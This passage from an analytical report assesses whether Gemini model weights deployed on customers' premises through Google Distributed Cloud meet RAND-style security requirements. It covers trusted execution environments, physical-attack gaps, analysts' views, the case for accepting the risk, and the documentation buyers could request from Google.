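5. **Judge the site by its weakest relevant result.** RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

The next table applies the fourth step to the public evidence as of December 2026. "Met" means Google's product documentation describes the protection, even if no outsider has tested it. Interviews and sales posts are not enough. "Not met" means public documents show a gap, and everything else is "unknown".

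| Requirement | Connected | Air-gapped | Cirrascale's appliance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini runs in a TEE | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Google documents this only for the connected form |
| The TEE resists physical attacks (RAND) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Intel excludes these attacks; Cirrascale's tamper response is undocumented |
| The TEE creates and keeps the key (RAND) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google has not explained where the key is |
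| Only audited, signed code runs (RAND) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Attestation can check the code, but no audit is known |
| The code outputs only responses (RAND) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The connected server also sends metrics, but perhaps from outside the TEE |
| Hardware limits the output (RAND) | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | The connected server has 100-gigabit links |
| Google or a security firm guards the room (RAND) | Not met in the customer's building | Unknown; varies by site | Not met in the customer's building; unknown in Cirrascale's | Depends on who runs the building |
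| No outsider controls the key service (Pattern Labs and Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No public description |
| Everyone involved can audit the code (Pattern Labs and Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google may allow this privately |

Cirrascale's column would look more like the connected one if the company confirmed that its appliance runs the same software.

How much the same result matters depends on the site. Suppose a ministry has an air-gapped site that Google operates, and its main worry is a dishonest repair technician. The TEE's weakness against physical attacks is a problem, but guards and Google's staff make it hard for the technician to exploit. Now suppose a regulator wants to know whether a hospital could copy Gemini from a connected server in its own basement. This site is better documented than the ministry's, but the hospital controls the guards, so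 the regulator has to rely on the hardware. The site fails because the hardware doesn't meet RAND's requirement.

AI companies don't reach SL4 themselves, so it would be unfair to expect it from a hospital. In an undated talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate, since companies don't publish their levels. Still, a company decides who may enter its own data center, which is one advantage over GDC.

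### What outside commentators said

Industry analysts mostly discussed the offer as a product. Chirag Dekate of Gartner told TechTarget in April 2025 that many clients were using open models such as Llama and DeepSeek on their own premises, and that there was nothing wrong with this. But Dekate said customers who also wanted a vendor's safety features and liability protection were "kind of out of luck" before Google's offer. Dekate didn't expect most companies to keep running AI on their own premises long term.

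Devin Dickerson of Forrester, another research firm, saw renewed interest in private data centers, partly because Broadcom had bought VMware, whose software many companies use to run their own servers. Dickerson also thought connecting AI to a company's own data mattered far more than the choice of model. Neither analyst assessed whether Gemini's weights would be safe.

Jang considered the safety of weights on confidential GPUs in general, but not for Gemini on GDC. Jang supports the technology and wants NIST to write standards for it. But Jang warns that having it is "not the same as robust security for high-stakes deployments", partly because of the H100's unencrypted memory and timing leaks. Jang recommends asking manufacturers how much they spend on outside audits and rewards for people who report flaws.

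Jang was especially concerned about American AI systems in foreign data centers, where a government could force local staff to cooperate. This could happen with GDC too. A customer might sign the contract in good faith, and its government could later order it to open the server.

### The case for accepting the risk

Google can reasonably argue that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. It has so far announced only Flash models for connected customers, so those customers' servers are a less attractive target than Google's own data centers. If Dickerson is right that a company's own data matters more than the choice of model, many customers will be happy with Flash, and Google can keep its most valuable weights in its own data centers. This argument is weaker for air-gapped sites, because Google gave them Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

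Google also knows who its customers are. A technician visits every connected site during the preview, and the customers named so far are mostly government agencies and established companies, which would have a lot to lose if Google caught them. Google probably screens buyers too, but it is not known to have published its criteria, so an outsider can't give it much credit for this. Screening also doesn't protect against an employee who acts alone or a government that takes over the building.

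Many of these organizations would otherwise run an open model. If a similar open model exists, a stolen copy of Gemini Flash adds little to what criminals can already do, and Google DeepMind's framework takes this into account. Google would still lose a trade secret, and the thief could study the stolen model for weaknesses that other Gemini models share, but these risks fall mainly on Google, which can choose to accept them.

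This is a fairly strong case for today's Flash models. It would be much weaker for a model that could speed up AI research or help substantially with a biological weapon, unless an equally capable model were already public. Buyers and regulators should therefore repeat the assessment whenever Google delivers a new model, even if the server stays the same.

### What to request from Google

Anyone who has to rely on the protection should ask Google for the following, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary:

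- **The rule for releasing the key.** It should require valid reports from both the processor and the GPUs, and accept only processors that Google has registered.
- **A description of the key's whole life.** This should cover who can reach it, whether other sites share it, and what happens after a power cut or at the end of the contract.
- **An outside audit of the code in the TEE**, with the fingerprints of the approved version and a way to confirm that the server is running it.
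- **A physical test of the same server model** by an independent laboratory. If there is none, Google should state in writing that it accepts the risk of physical attacks by the owner.
- **The security level that Google has assigned to the delivered model**, and its reasons for thinking that this particular site meets it.
- **The rules for old software and old drives**, including how quickly a site must install a security fix and who confirms that a failed drive has been destroyed.
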